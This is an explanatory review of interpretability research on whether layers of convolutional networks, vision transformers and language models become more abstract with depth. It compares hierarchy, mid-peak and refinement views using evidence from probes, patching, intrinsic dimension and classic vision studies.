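# Do neural networks become more abstract with depth? The evidence from convolutional networks, vision transformers and language models

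## What "more abstract with depth" means and how it is measured

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a series of stages called layers. Each layer transforms a list of numbers and passes the result to the next. Training sets the millions or billions of adjustable values inside the layers, and nobody specifies in advance what any one layer should compute. Researchers have to work that out afterwards, in a field called interpretability.

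The best-known answer comes from image recognition. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus visualised what AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, had learned. They found edge detectors in the early layers and responses to increasingly complex patterns in later ones, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. This finding became a common account of deep networks in general, which holds that layers detect simple features at first and abstract ones later.

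That account is the hierarchy view, in which each layer builds more abstract features from those of the previous layer. It has two rivals. In the mid-peak view, abstraction peaks in the middle layers and then falls towards the output. In the refinement view, layers make small updates to a shared state rather than forming levels of abstraction. Which view fits the evidence depends a good deal on how "abstract" is defined and measured.

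### Layers, features, token positions and the residual stream

Depth is the number of layers the network has applied so far. Networks have different numbers of layers, so it is often more useful to give relative depth, which is a layer's number divided by the total. For example, layer 8 of a 32-layer network and layer 3 of a 12-layer network are both at a relative depth of 0.25. A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for a given input.

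A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. For example, an image classifier might have a direction for "green", and a photograph of a lawn would produce activations far along it. Researchers look for directions because single units often respond to several unrelated things. Barez and colleagues add a causal condition to the definition, requiring that a feature's activation both predict the concept and affect how the network behaves with respect to it. Many studies check only whether the activation predicts the concept.

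Most current language models, and many image models, are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into pieces called tokens and keeps a separate list of numbers, or vector, for each one. A token's place in the sequence is its token position. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits the word "Colosseum" into four tokens. In an image model, the tokens are square patches of the picture. In a language model, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions, so only the last position has access to the whole text.

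The vector at a token position, followed through all the layers, is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described it as a communication channel: each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. After layer n the stream is therefore a plain sum,

hₙ = h₀ + (output of layer 1) + … + (output of layer n),

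where h₀ encodes little more than which token stands at that position. Take the word "Tower" in a sentence about where the Eiffel Tower is. Lincroft and colleagues applied a model's final output step to its layer-20 state at that word, a technique called the logit lens, and the closest tokens included "France" in first place and "Paris" in third. Earlier layers had added the location to a vector that began as a fragment of a name. What a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer actively deletes it, which will matter below.

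### Four meanings of "abstract"

Researchers use the word in at least four senses, often without saying which.

One sense of "more abstract" is based on span, where a feature is more abstract if it depends on a wider stretch of the input. The number of objects in a picture is more abstract than the colour of one patch, because it depends on the whole picture rather than on that patch alone. Another sense is based on computation, where a feature is more abstract if it takes more processing to extract. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (Fel, Béthune and colleagues, 2024) scores features on roughly this basis, by how early in a network a simple classifier can read them.

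A third sense is invariance, meaning that a feature stays the same when surface detail changes. "The dog is asleep" and "Der Hund schläft" share no words, but a feature for their shared meaning would respond equally to both. The last sense is distance from both the raw input and the output the model is about to produce. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 counts to five. The Jacobian lens, a readout that refines the logit lens, detected "halfway" and "done" in the model's intermediate layers, though neither word occurs in the prompt or the reply.

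These senses of "abstract" can rank the same two features in opposite orders. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) gave language models a guessing game with four nonsense words, including "baf" and "teq". The model answered "left" or "right" to each word and received a reward if it was correct. The correct answers depended on which of two hidden contexts was in force. Every answer was reversed between the two contexts, and the game switched between them without warning. The model therefore had to keep track of both the current word and the current context.

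To test for invariance, the researchers trained a classifier to tell two words apart in one context and tested it in the other. It was right about 99 per cent of the time, and the representation of the word was already well established in the lower layers. For the hidden context, they trained on one pair of words and tested on a different pair. Accuracy was 85 per cent in sessions where the model had inferred the switch and 75 per cent where it had not. The word is therefore more abstract than the context on this measure, but less abstract on every other, since it concerns a single item, takes almost no computation and is as close to the raw input as a feature can be. The context depends on the history of the game, has to be inferred and appears nowhere in the text, and its representation grew stronger with depth. Part of the problem is that a representation is always invariant to some particular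 change. The code for "baf" holds across contexts, but there is no reason to expect it to hold across spellings.

The choice of definition also partly decides between the three views before anyone runs an experiment. If "abstract" means far from both input and output, the last layer of a language model can hardly be the most abstract, because its state has to yield the next token directly. If it means needing more computation, measured in the network's own layers, then whatever becomes readable only at the end of the network is the most abstract by definition.

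### Three strengths of the claim

"Later layers are more abstract" can mean that every feature in a later layer is more abstract than the features in earlier ones. That is almost certainly false for networks with a shared stream or similar shortcuts. Fel and colleagues extracted 10,000 features from the next-to-last layer of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and found detectors for the colours of grass and sky among them. A simple classifier could read such colour features throughout the network, because the connections that bypass each block had carried them forward to the end. One could restrict the claim to what each layer newly adds, but that is a different claim and harder to test.

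A weaker version of the claim is that the average feature becomes more abstract with depth. Testing this requires a complete list of the features in each layer and a rule for weighting them, and both depend on the extraction method. A method that splits "dog" into twenty breeds in one layer but treats it as one feature in another will shift the average, even if the network represents dogs the same way in both layers.

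The weakest version of the claim is that abstract features first appear in later layers than simple ones. This could be true even of a network whose late layers contain many colour detectors, or whose abstract features fade before the output. Defenders of all three views could accept it. A study that finds edges early and objects late supports this version but does not, by itself, support a stronger one.

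### Why information becomes easier to read

The most common method in this research is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare to a thermometer placed at many points in the network. The researcher freezes the network, records one layer's activations for many inputs labelled for some property, and trains a classifier to predict the labels from those activations. The classifier can only compute a weighted sum of the activations for each label and pick the label with the highest score. If it does well on new inputs, the property can be read from that layer.

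In ResNet-50, probes that had to name the object in a photograph were wrong 99 per cent of the time at the input, 94 per cent after the first block of layers and 31 per cent after the sixteenth. At first sight this conflicts with a basic theorem. Each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before and has no other access to the image. The data processing inequality then guarantees that information about the label Y cannot grow from one layer H₁ to the next layer H₂:

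I(Y; H₂) ≤ I(Y; H₁),

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other.

There is no contradiction, because mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Alain and Bengio make the point with a photograph of a lion next to the same file printed out as raw code. The code contains at least as much information, but only the picture would help a person who had to run. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this into a definition. They fix a family V of predictors that the reader may use, and define the usable information in X about Y as

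I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

The first term on the right is the lowest average error (measured as negative log-probability) that any predictor in V can reach without seeing X, and the second is the lowest with X. If V contains every possible predictor, the result is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only simple predictors, processing X can increase the result. For example, decrypting a message adds no information to the ciphertext, but it makes the message readable to someone who cannot break codes. Similarly, a layer can make a property easier for a linear probe to read without adding information about it. *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023) concludes that when probe accuracy rises, the network has not recovered any information it had lost.

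Probe curves need careful interpretation because probe error can fall with depth for reasons other than learning. Wider layers tend to make classes easier to separate, a relationship that *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers* (2023) examines mathematically. Alain and Bengio averaged each channel of ResNet-50 to a single number, so their early probes worked from 256 numbers and their last ones from 2,048. Width cannot fully explain the improvement, however, because error still fell from 77 to 51 per cent over six consecutive blocks of equal width. Untrained layers can also help a probe. In a small digit classifier with random weights, error dropped from 8 to 2 per cent along the network. An improvement with depth is therefore evidence of learning only to the extent that it exceeds the improvement in an untrained network.

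A probe may also detect something other than the property it is meant to measure. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a probe for grammatical category that relies on word identity, which works because a given word usually belongs to the same category. Critics also dispute whether the layer at which a probe first succeeds is the layer that computed the property. Researchers who need a single layer often take one from the middle, on the rule of thumb that information is richest there. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) treats that as only a heuristic, and testing every layer as the way to find the best one for a given property.

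### Comparing layers and listing their features

Other measures don't require a target property. One is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similar two layers are. The researcher runs the same inputs through the network and, for each layer, tabulates how similar the activations are for every pair of inputs. The researcher then subtracts the averages from both tables and computes the correlation between them. A score of 1 means that the two layers arrange the inputs in the same way, up to rotation and overall scale, and a score near 0 means that the arrangements are unrelated. CKA can show where a network reorganises its inputs, but it doesn't show which of two dissimilar layers is more abstract.

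The choice of similarity measure also matters. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) used a measure based on the ranks of nearest neighbours. CKA gave broadly similar results, but two other widely used measures gave no interpretable result on the same models.

Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways in which activations vary, which can be much smaller than the number of values in the vector. A long curved wire, for example, occupies three-dimensional space but has an intrinsic dimension of one. Cheng and colleagues estimated intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbouring points. In d dimensions, the number of points within a distance r grows as r to the power d, so the distance must increase by a factor of 2^(1/d) to include twice as many neighbours. That factor is 2 on a line, about 1.41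 on a surface and 1.07 in ten dimensions, so d can be calculated from the measured ratio of distances. In five language models with 4,096 values per vector, the estimates were of the order of ten. They formed a peak across the layers that shrank markedly when the researchers shuffled the words of the text and was absent in untrained models, so it reflects learned linguistic structure and not vocabulary alone. Intrinsic dimension doesn't identify what is varying, so Cheng and colleagues also needed probes and other tests to interpret the peak as a phase of abstraction.

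Researchers extract features with sparse autoencoders, small networks that expand a layer's activations into a much longer list of features, few of them active at once, and then reconstruct the original activations from that list. They interpret each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. They typically train a separate autoencoder for every layer (*From Noise to Narrative* (2025) uses twelve for a twelve-layer transformer), so following a feature through the network means matching features from independently produced lists. Barez and colleagues describe further problems: some features never activate, some are duplicates, broad features split into narrow ones or absorb one another, and a second training run from a different random start yields a different list. These problems are reasons to be wary of any average taken over such a list. The interpretations can also be wrong.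 *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites work in which features selected for their association with reasoning often turned out to track particular words.

### Present, readable and used information

Information is present in a layer if some decoder, however powerful, could recover it. It is readable if a specified simple decoder can recover it, and used if changing it changes what the network does. Probes measure readability, but a network may make little use of information that is readable. In an experiment in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a language model had to pick the right value from about fifty candidates. When it picked the wrong one, a linear probe on its final layer still found the right one 73.9 per cent of the time, against 2 per cent by chance. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that category relations, which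 link a concept to its parent, were linearly readable in four models. In one of these, Qwen3 14B, the directions that encoded them had only a weak effect on the model's word predictions.

To test whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers have to intervene on the network. In ablation, they remove a layer, a component or a direction and record what the network can no longer do. One version deletes exactly the information that a probe has found, and experiments of this type have shown that probe accuracy does not always reflect how much a property matters to the task. When ablation has no effect, the result is hard to interpret, because transformers often hold the same information in several places and the remaining copies may compensate.

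Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the network into another. Lincroft and colleagues gave a model one sentence about the Eiffel Tower and another about the city of the Colosseum, which it completed with "Rome". When they replaced a single activation in the Colosseum run with its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run, the answer became "Paris". Replacing that activation was enough to change the answer in that sentence, but the result doesn't explain how the model gets from landmark to city. Barez and colleagues warn that a component with a strong effect may be only a small part of the mechanism.

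In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) used both probes and patching on a twelve-layer vision transformer that they had trained to count black shapes on a grid. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count with over 90 per cent accuracy from the representations of patches that contained shapes, but swapping those representations between images had no effect on the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probe was far less accurate on the same patches. Yet when Huang and Chang replaced the representation of the shape in a one-shape image with that of the same shape in a two-shape image, the model answered "two", although the input image still contained only one shape. The pattern was consistent over 20 pairs of images, though the model was small and the images were artificial.

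By the middle layers, a probe could read the count with over 90 per cent accuracy from the token that summarises the whole image for the classifier, but swapping that token changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that the middle layers were still moving information from the patches into the summary token, so later additions outweighed whatever the researchers had swapped in. Probing would therefore place the count at an earlier layer than patching would for the summary token, but at a later layer for the patches.

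## The view that each layer builds more abstract features from the last

### From the cat's visual cortex to deep learning

The hierarchy view started as a hypothesis about the brain. In *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) recorded from 303 single cells in anaesthetised cats while shining patterns of light on a screen facing the animals. They classed 233 of the cells as "simple". A typical simple cell fired when a narrow slit of light fell at one place and one angle, and turning the slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually greatly weakened or abolished the response. The other 70 cells were "complex". Most of these also responded best to a particular angle, but the slit could fall almost anywhere within a wider region.

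Hubel and Wiesel proposed that the cortex produces these responses in two steps. Cells on the route from the eye to the cortex respond to small spots. A simple cell connected to several of these cells, whose spots lie in a row, would respond to a slit along that row. A complex cell connected to many simple cells that prefer the same angle at slightly different positions would respond to the slit wherever it falls. Hubel and Wiesel had no direct evidence of this wiring and warned readers not to take their diagrams literally, but they thought complex cells probably draw on simpler ones.

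Fukushima (1980), in *Neocognitron*, turned the scheme into a working computer model and extended it upwards. Each stage of the model has two layers. Cells in the first layer each learn to respond to a particular pattern in the previous stage. A cell in the second layer responds strongly when at least one of a cluster of neighbouring first-layer cells detects the pattern they share. Fukushima stacked three such stages, so cells at the top drew on the whole input. After repeated exposure to a set of shapes, a different top cell responded to each shape, wherever the shape appeared. He knew that the biology did not fit neatly, because some fibres bypass the simple cells and connect directly to complex ones, but he kept the hierarchy as a description of the main flow of information. Neuroscientists still argue about the hierarchy. *Wider Than the Sky*, an article from August 2025, criticises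 the "deceitful clarity" of the standard hierarchical model of the senses.

Convolutional networks descend from the neocognitron. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across the image, so it tests for the same patterns at every position. A pooling layer then keeps the strongest response in each neighbourhood, which makes exact position matter less. The main addition to the neocognitron's design was backpropagation, a training method that adjusts all the layers together to reduce errors at the output.

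The best-known statement of the hierarchy view is LeCun, Bengio and Hinton's review article *Deep learning* (2015). In their account, the first layer of an image network typically detects edges at particular places and angles. The second detects motifs, which are arrangements of edges. The third may combine motifs into parts of familiar objects, and later layers detect objects as combinations of parts. They expect this order because they think images are organised this way, and they describe a similar hierarchy in speech and text, from sounds through syllables and words to sentences.

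LeCun and colleagues also explain the purpose of the extra levels, using the example of a Samoyed, a white dog that looks like a wolf. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses may have very little in common pixel by pixel, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose may look nearly identical. A classifier therefore has to ignore large differences while responding to tiny ones. They argue that each layer does a little of both, transforming its input into a "slightly more abstract" representation. On this account, span, computation and invariance all increase together, so people who hold this view have had little reason to separate them.

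### Why depth makes some functions cheap

The theoretical argument for the hierarchy is that it is efficient. LeCun and colleagues point out that composing layers can give an advantage exponential in depth, provided the data is suitably structured as parts within parts.

The usual illustration is parity, the task of determining whether an odd number of inputs are on. An XOR gate does this for two inputs. With 16 inputs, eight XOR gates can handle the pairs, four more can combine those results, then two, then one, for a total of 15 gates in 4 layers.

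Now suppose the formula can have only two levels, a list of AND conditions joined by a single OR. Each condition has to specify all 16 inputs, because flipping an unspecified input would change the correct answer but leave the condition satisfied. The formula needs a separate condition for every pattern with an odd number of inputs on, which is half of 2¹⁶, or 32,768. With 32 inputs, the layered circuit needs 31 gates in 5 layers, while the two-level formula needs more than two billion conditions.

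The example somewhat overstates the advantage of depth, because units in a neural network can compute more than AND gates can. A unit can add up its inputs and fire if the total reaches a threshold. One layer of sixteen such units, firing at totals of at least 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 16, is enough to compute parity. The output adds the first unit's value, subtracts the second's, adds the third's, and so on. The result is 1 when the total of the inputs is odd and 0 when it is even.

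Other functions do reward depth even with realistic units. Modern networks often use units that output zero below a threshold and rise in a straight line above it. Two of them can compute

T(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½),

which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying T to its own output doubles the number of straight pieces. Ten layers of two units each therefore produce a zigzag of 1,024 pieces. In a network with a single hidden layer, each unit contributes at most one bend, so the same zigzag takes 1,023 units instead of 20.

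This argument shows that a deep network can get by with much less computation if it reuses intermediate results. It doesn't show that training finds such a solution, or that the intermediate results resemble motifs and parts. Even in the parity circuit, the same 15 gates can form a chain instead of a hierarchy, with each gate updating a running answer with one more input. That arrangement resembles the refinement view more than the hierarchy view.

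### How convolution forces span to grow

The design of a convolutional network guarantees that the hierarchy view holds for span. With 3×3 filters that move one pixel at a time, a unit in the first layer depends on a window of the image 3 pixels wide. A unit in the second layer combines a 3×3 block of first-layer units, whose windows are offset from their neighbours' by one pixel, so it depends on a window 5 pixels wide. Each further layer adds 2 pixels, so a unit in layer L depends on a window 2L + 1 pixels wide, which is 11 pixels after five layers.

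Growth at this rate would be far too slow for photographs: it would take 112 layers to span an image of 224 pixels. Designers speed it up by moving the filters in larger steps, called strides, or by pooling. In general, the width R of the window in layer L is

R_L = R_(L−1) + (k − 1) × s₁ × s₂ × … × s_(L−1),

where k is the width of the layer's filter and s₁, s₂ and so on are the strides of the layers before it. With 3×3 filters and a stride of 2 throughout, the widths are 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63.

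A feature that depends on 60 pixels at once therefore cannot appear in the first four layers of that last network. If "abstract" means depending on a wide area of the image, this supports the weakest version of the claim, that abstract features first appear in later layers. It doesn't support the stronger versions, because the window only sets an upper limit on the area a unit can use. A unit in layer 5 may give almost all its weight to the centre of its window and respond to a patch of colour. The limit also applies to an untrained network with random filters, so it isn't evidence about what networks learn. It doesn't apply to a vision transformer, where any patch can draw on any other from the first layer.

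### What the units respond to

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, studied what training adds by examining an eight-layer network modelled on AlexNet and trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They selected the images that most strongly activated a given feature map, which is the grid of responses from one filter. For each image, they set all other activations in that layer to zero and ran the network's operations approximately in reverse, down to the pixels. This produced a picture of the structure in the image that had caused the response.

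Feature maps in layer 2 responded to corners and combinations of edges and colours. Layer 3 had maps for textures, such as mesh patterns, and for text. Many maps in layer 4 were specific to a type of object, such as dogs' faces or birds' legs. Layer 5 had maps for whole objects in varied poses, including dogs and keyboards. These pictures support the weakest version of the claim in terms of span and computation. But one map in layer 5 responded to the grass behind the objects, as some late features of ResNet-50 do, which is a counterexample to the strongest version.

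The same researchers measured invariance more directly by shifting, rotating and rescaling five images. Small changes dramatically altered the activations in layer 1 but affected those in layer 7 much less. The output was stable under shifts and rescaling but generally not under rotation. This is good evidence that the network becomes more invariant to some changes between layers 1 and 7, but a comparison of only two layers cannot show a steady increase.

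The visualisations have two weaknesses. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), a survey, points out that interpreting them is subjective and is usually done by the people who invented the method. The method also reuses the positions of the strongest responses to the original photograph in each pooling step, so some of the recognisable structure in a visualisation comes from the photograph. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) reports that, in a network without pooling, the method failed to produce sharp, recognisable images for the higher layers.

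In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) measured which concepts a network's units detect, rather than judging by eye. They assembled a set of images with labels for 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, meaning one filter and its map of responses, they marked the places where its activation was in the top 0.5 per cent and compared them with the labelled regions for every concept. If the overlap was more than 4 per cent of the combined area, they counted the unit as a detector for that concept. If several concepts qualified, they kept the best match.

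They applied this to all five convolutional layers of two AlexNets, one trained to classify objects and the other scenes. Colour and texture detectors dominated layers 1 and 2, while more object and part detectors appeared in layer 5. Of the classic studies, this one comes closest to supporting the middle version of the claim, that the average feature becomes more abstract with depth. Training also matters, since AlexNets trained without human labels, for instance to colour black-and-white photographs, had many texture detectors in their last convolutional layer but relatively few object detectors.

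However, this count is biased and misses much of what the early layers do. The list of concepts includes many objects but no edges at particular angles, which are supposed to be the main features the first layer detects. Bau and colleagues also asked people to judge the automatic labels. For units that people could interpret, they accepted 37 per cent of the labels in layer 1 and 71 per cent in layer 5.

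The result also depends on treating single units as the features. Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the 256 activations of layer 5 in the scene network, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of the old ones. The rotation can be undone, so it loses no information, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. They concluded that training aligns concepts with individual units. This complicates comparisons between layers, because one layer could represent just as many objects as another but score far lower if it represents them along mixed directions.

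More recent visualisations don't rely on photographs. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) started from random noise and adjusted it over 1,000 steps to activate a chosen unit as strongly as possible. In MobileNet, a small convolutional network, the early layers produced edges, stripes and fine textures. The middle layers produced honeycombs, checkerboards and spirals, and the later ones produced fur, eyes and radial patterns that suggest flowers or faces. In ResNet50V2, the deeper blocks produced recognisable parts of objects. The order that Zeiler and Fergus reported therefore doesn't depend on their method or on AlexNet. Interpreting the images is still subjective, and a unit that produces fur may be detecting a texture rather than an animal. This possibility is central to a long dispute about whether these networks recognise objects by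 shape at all.

### How readable and how transferable the features are

Another way to compare layers is to test how useful their features are. Zeiler and Fergus fitted a linear classifier to the features from single layers of their trained network, using a new collection of photographs in 101 categories with 30 training images for each. Accuracy rose from 44.8 per cent at layer 1 to 76.6 per cent at layer 4 and 86.2 per cent at layer 5, then fell slightly to 85.5 per cent at layer 7. On a harder collection with 256 categories, accuracy rose from 24.6 per cent at layer 1 to 65.6 per cent at layer 5 and 71.7 per cent at layer 7.

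Alain and Bengio made this kind of test systematic with their linear probes. In ResNet-50, the probes' error fell steadily with depth, except for a rise of one percentage point where the network reduces its image resolution. They found the same steady improvement in Inception v3, another image classifier. This surprised them, because training optimizes only what the last layer makes separable, so any improvement in the intermediate layers is a by-product.

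This is the strongest computational evidence for a gradual build-up, but it concerns a single property. The probes predicted the object class, which the network had learned to output, and the class could become steadily easier to predict even if many simple features survived to the end. Alain and Bengio also recognised that the layers of a ResNet might be repeating much the same operation, refining the representation slightly each time. One would expect a steady curve in that case too.

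We also can't infer how many levels of abstraction a network has from its number of layers. Alain and Bengio built a 128-layer network with a connection that bypassed the first half, and their probes showed that the bypassed half did nothing useful even after the network had learned its task. Zeiler and Fergus retrained their copy of AlexNet with some layers removed. Its error rose from 40.5 per cent to 45.4 without layers 3 and 4, to 44.8 without layers 6 and 7, and to 71.3 without all four. The network needed a certain depth, but neither pair of layers was indispensable, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed sequence in which one layer must supply motifs and the next parts.

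In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues tested how specific each layer's features are to the task the network was trained on. They randomly split 1,000 classes of photographs into two sets of 500 and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the first n layers of one network, froze them, and trained new layers on top to classify the other set. As a control, they repeated this with layers copied from a network trained on the set being classified.

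Layers 1 and 2 transferred almost perfectly. Copying three layers lowered accuracy slightly, and copying four or more lowered it further. In the control, networks with frozen middle layers did worse even on their original task, because neighbouring layers had adapted to each other in ways that the fresh layers could not relearn. This effect accounted for most of the loss at layers 3 to 5, but it faded at layers 6 and 7, where most of the loss came from features specific to the original classes. The loss was also greater for less similar tasks. By the last copied layer, it reached 8 per cent between the two random sets of classes and 25 per cent when one set contained man-made things and the other natural ones.

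The results from the 101 categories, where later layers were more useful for a new task, differ from this result because Zeiler and Fergus added only a linear classifier to the copied layers. A late layer therefore had the advantage of more processing. Yosinski and colleagues retrained all the remaining layers, so copying fewer layers did not reduce the processing and left more of the network free to adapt. Both results fit a network whose later layers contribute more to classification, in a form increasingly tailored to the original classes.

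Whether features that are more specific to the task are also more abstract depends on how "abstract" is defined. A detector for Siamese cats takes more computation than an edge detector and ignores more surface detail, so it is more abstract by those measures. But it is also closer to the output, which makes it less abstract if distance from the output counts. The transfer experiments are therefore evidence that the kind of feature changes with depth, but they can't be used to choose between the hierarchy view and the mid-peak view.

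### What the view predicts for goals and plans

A plan here means a representation of a future output or action that causally shapes the steps leading to it. A goal is a representation of an outcome that causally steers behaviour towards it across situations. Both seem highly abstract, so if each layer builds on the one before, they should appear late, after the features they combine. For example, a chess network's plan to trap the queen should appear in a later layer than its representation of the squares the queen can reach, and deleting the representation of those squares should disrupt the plan. On the strongest version of the view, plans and goals should appear in the last layers.

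That advice relies on the classic studies, which all used image classifiers. A classifier's output is itself an abstract category, so its most abstract features can be in its last layers. A language model has to output a particular next token, and a chess network a particular move. Researchers have reported a hierarchy in language models too, with BERT appearing to process grammar before meaning, but a model that forms a plan still needs some layers to turn it into a word. Someone who holds the hierarchy view can allow for this by saying that the hierarchy ends before the output, but they would then be accepting much of the mid-peak view. The weakest version of the hierarchy view is compatible with both positions, but it only helps to set the earliest layer worth searching, since a plan or goal should not appear before the features it depends on.

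## The view that abstraction peaks in the middle of the network

The mid-peak view starts from the fact that a language model reads and produces tokens, so both ends of the network work with pieces of words. On this view, the early layers combine word pieces into concepts, the middle layers work with content tied neither to the words already read nor to the word about to be produced, and the last layers convert the result into a next token. Whether this differs from a hierarchy with an output stage attached depends on how much of the network the decline in abstraction takes up, and on whether the later layers are less abstract in any sense besides being closer to the output.

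### From word pieces to concepts

Each transformer layer has two parts. Attention copies information from earlier token positions, and a small network called an MLP then processes each position separately. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, illustrates how they combine with a sentence that begins "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". His example appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of invited responses to an Anthropic paper. At the token "Jordan", attention adds the information that the previous token was "Michael". The MLPs use the sum of the two as a key to look up facts about this person. They retrieve both "basketball" and "Chicago", although the words that show which one is needed come later in the sentence.

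In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) propose that language models in general work in four stages. The first is detokenization, the joining of word pieces.

| Stage | What the layers do | Main sign of it |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and names | Removing or swapping the first layer ruins the output |
| Feature engineering | Build features from the context | Probes improve, but the logit lens shows little progress towards the next token |
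| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidate next tokens | From about halfway, neurons appear that raise the probability of particular tokens |
| Residual sharpening | Remove features that no longer help | Neurons that lower tokens' probability outnumber those that raise it |

Lad and colleagues based this scheme on experiments with eight models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, which had between 12 and 48 layers, using a million tokens of text. They removed one layer at a time, so that the residual stream passed straight to the next, and separately swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. Changes to layers away from the ends left the models with 72 to 95 per cent of their original accuracy in predicting the next token. Swapping two layers did less harm than removing one. Interfering with the first layer severely damaged the predictions, spreading the probability thinly over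 a great many tokens.

Lad and colleagues infer that the first layer acts more like an extension of the initial token vectors than an ordinary layer. Consistent with this, the early layers attended more to the previous five tokens than later layers did, as expected if they were joining tokens into words and names.

The evidence for a distinct final stage is less consistent. Swapping the last two layers severely disrupted the predictions of the Pythia models but largely preserved those of the GPT-2 models, which is a problem for a scheme meant to be universal. The robustness of the middle layers also does not show that they are abstract. Neighbouring layers that can be swapped without much harm may all be making similar small adjustments, which would be consistent with the refinement view. Lad and colleagues base their account of what the middle layers represent on earlier work, in which steering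 a model's sentiment or its representation of truth, for example, worked best in second-stage layers. They also caution that the stages overlap and that particular kinds of token may develop differently.

### Which layer gives the best representation

If abstraction peaks in the middle, middle layers should be the best place to get a general-purpose summary of a text. A search engine, for instance, may summarize each document as a single vector, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. Engineers usually take this vector from the model's last layer.

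*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) compared every layer of several kinds of model on 32 such tasks, which involved classifying texts, grouping them or ranking them by relevance. The models included Pythia and Llama 3, which predict the next token; BERT, which fills in blanks; and Mamba, which doesn't use attention. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average absolute improvement ranged from 2 to 16 per cent, and the best layer was often near the middle of the network.

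This is some of the better evidence that something useful declines before the output. Part of the gain may be luck, because the best of several dozen layers will tend to beat any single layer chosen in advance, but luck could hardly explain an average gain of 16 per cent over many tasks. A bigger problem is that a useful layer need not be abstract. Skean and colleagues suggest that the middle layers balance keeping information against discarding noise, while the last layer becomes too specialised in the training task. A layer could strike that balance and still contain a lot of surface detail.

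They also measured how spread out the token vectors within a text are, using an entropy

S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along the i-th principal direction. If all the tokens in a text point the same way, one share is 1 and S is 0. If they spread evenly over eight directions, S is log 8, so raising e to the power S gives a rough count of the directions in use. In the models that predict the next token, representations became markedly more compressed in the middle layers. BERT changed less. Skean and colleagues found a similar bottleneck in image transformers trained to predict the next piece of a picture, and concluded that the training objective matters more than the type of data.

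This could be compatible with the peak in intrinsic dimension that Cheng and colleagues found in the middle of five language models, though the two results seem to conflict. The entropy is measured across the tokens within one text, whereas Cheng and colleagues took the last token of each of many texts. Both results could hold in the same layer if the tokens of one sentence become more alike as they come to represent its overall meaning, while different sentences move apart. All five models have 32 layers. In four of them, the peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23.

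To find out what happens at the peak, Cheng and colleagues asked whether texts that are close together in one layer are also close together in another. For N texts, they calculated

Δ(A → B) = (2/N²) × Σ (rank in B of each text's nearest neighbour in A).

If nearest neighbours in layer A don't predict those in layer B, the average rank is about N/2, the ranks sum to about N²/2 and Δ is 1. If every text has the same nearest neighbour in both layers, each rank is 1 and Δ is close to 0. Δ from each layer to the first peaked at roughly the same depth as intrinsic dimension, where a text's nearest neighbours were no longer the ones it had in the first layer.

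Cheng and colleagues interpret this as a shift from the input to higher-level information. It is weaker evidence for that than it seems, because the vector at the last position initially encodes little more than the last token. Two texts are neighbours in the first layer largely because they end in the same or a similar word, so any use of the preceding words would change which texts are neighbours. The other tests provide stronger evidence. Around the peak, probes for grammar and meaning went from poor to fair, and the representations first became good enough for classifying film reviews as positive or negative and comments as toxic or not. The arrangement of texts in one model's highest-dimensional layers also predicted the arrangement in another's, which suggests that these layers represent similar content.

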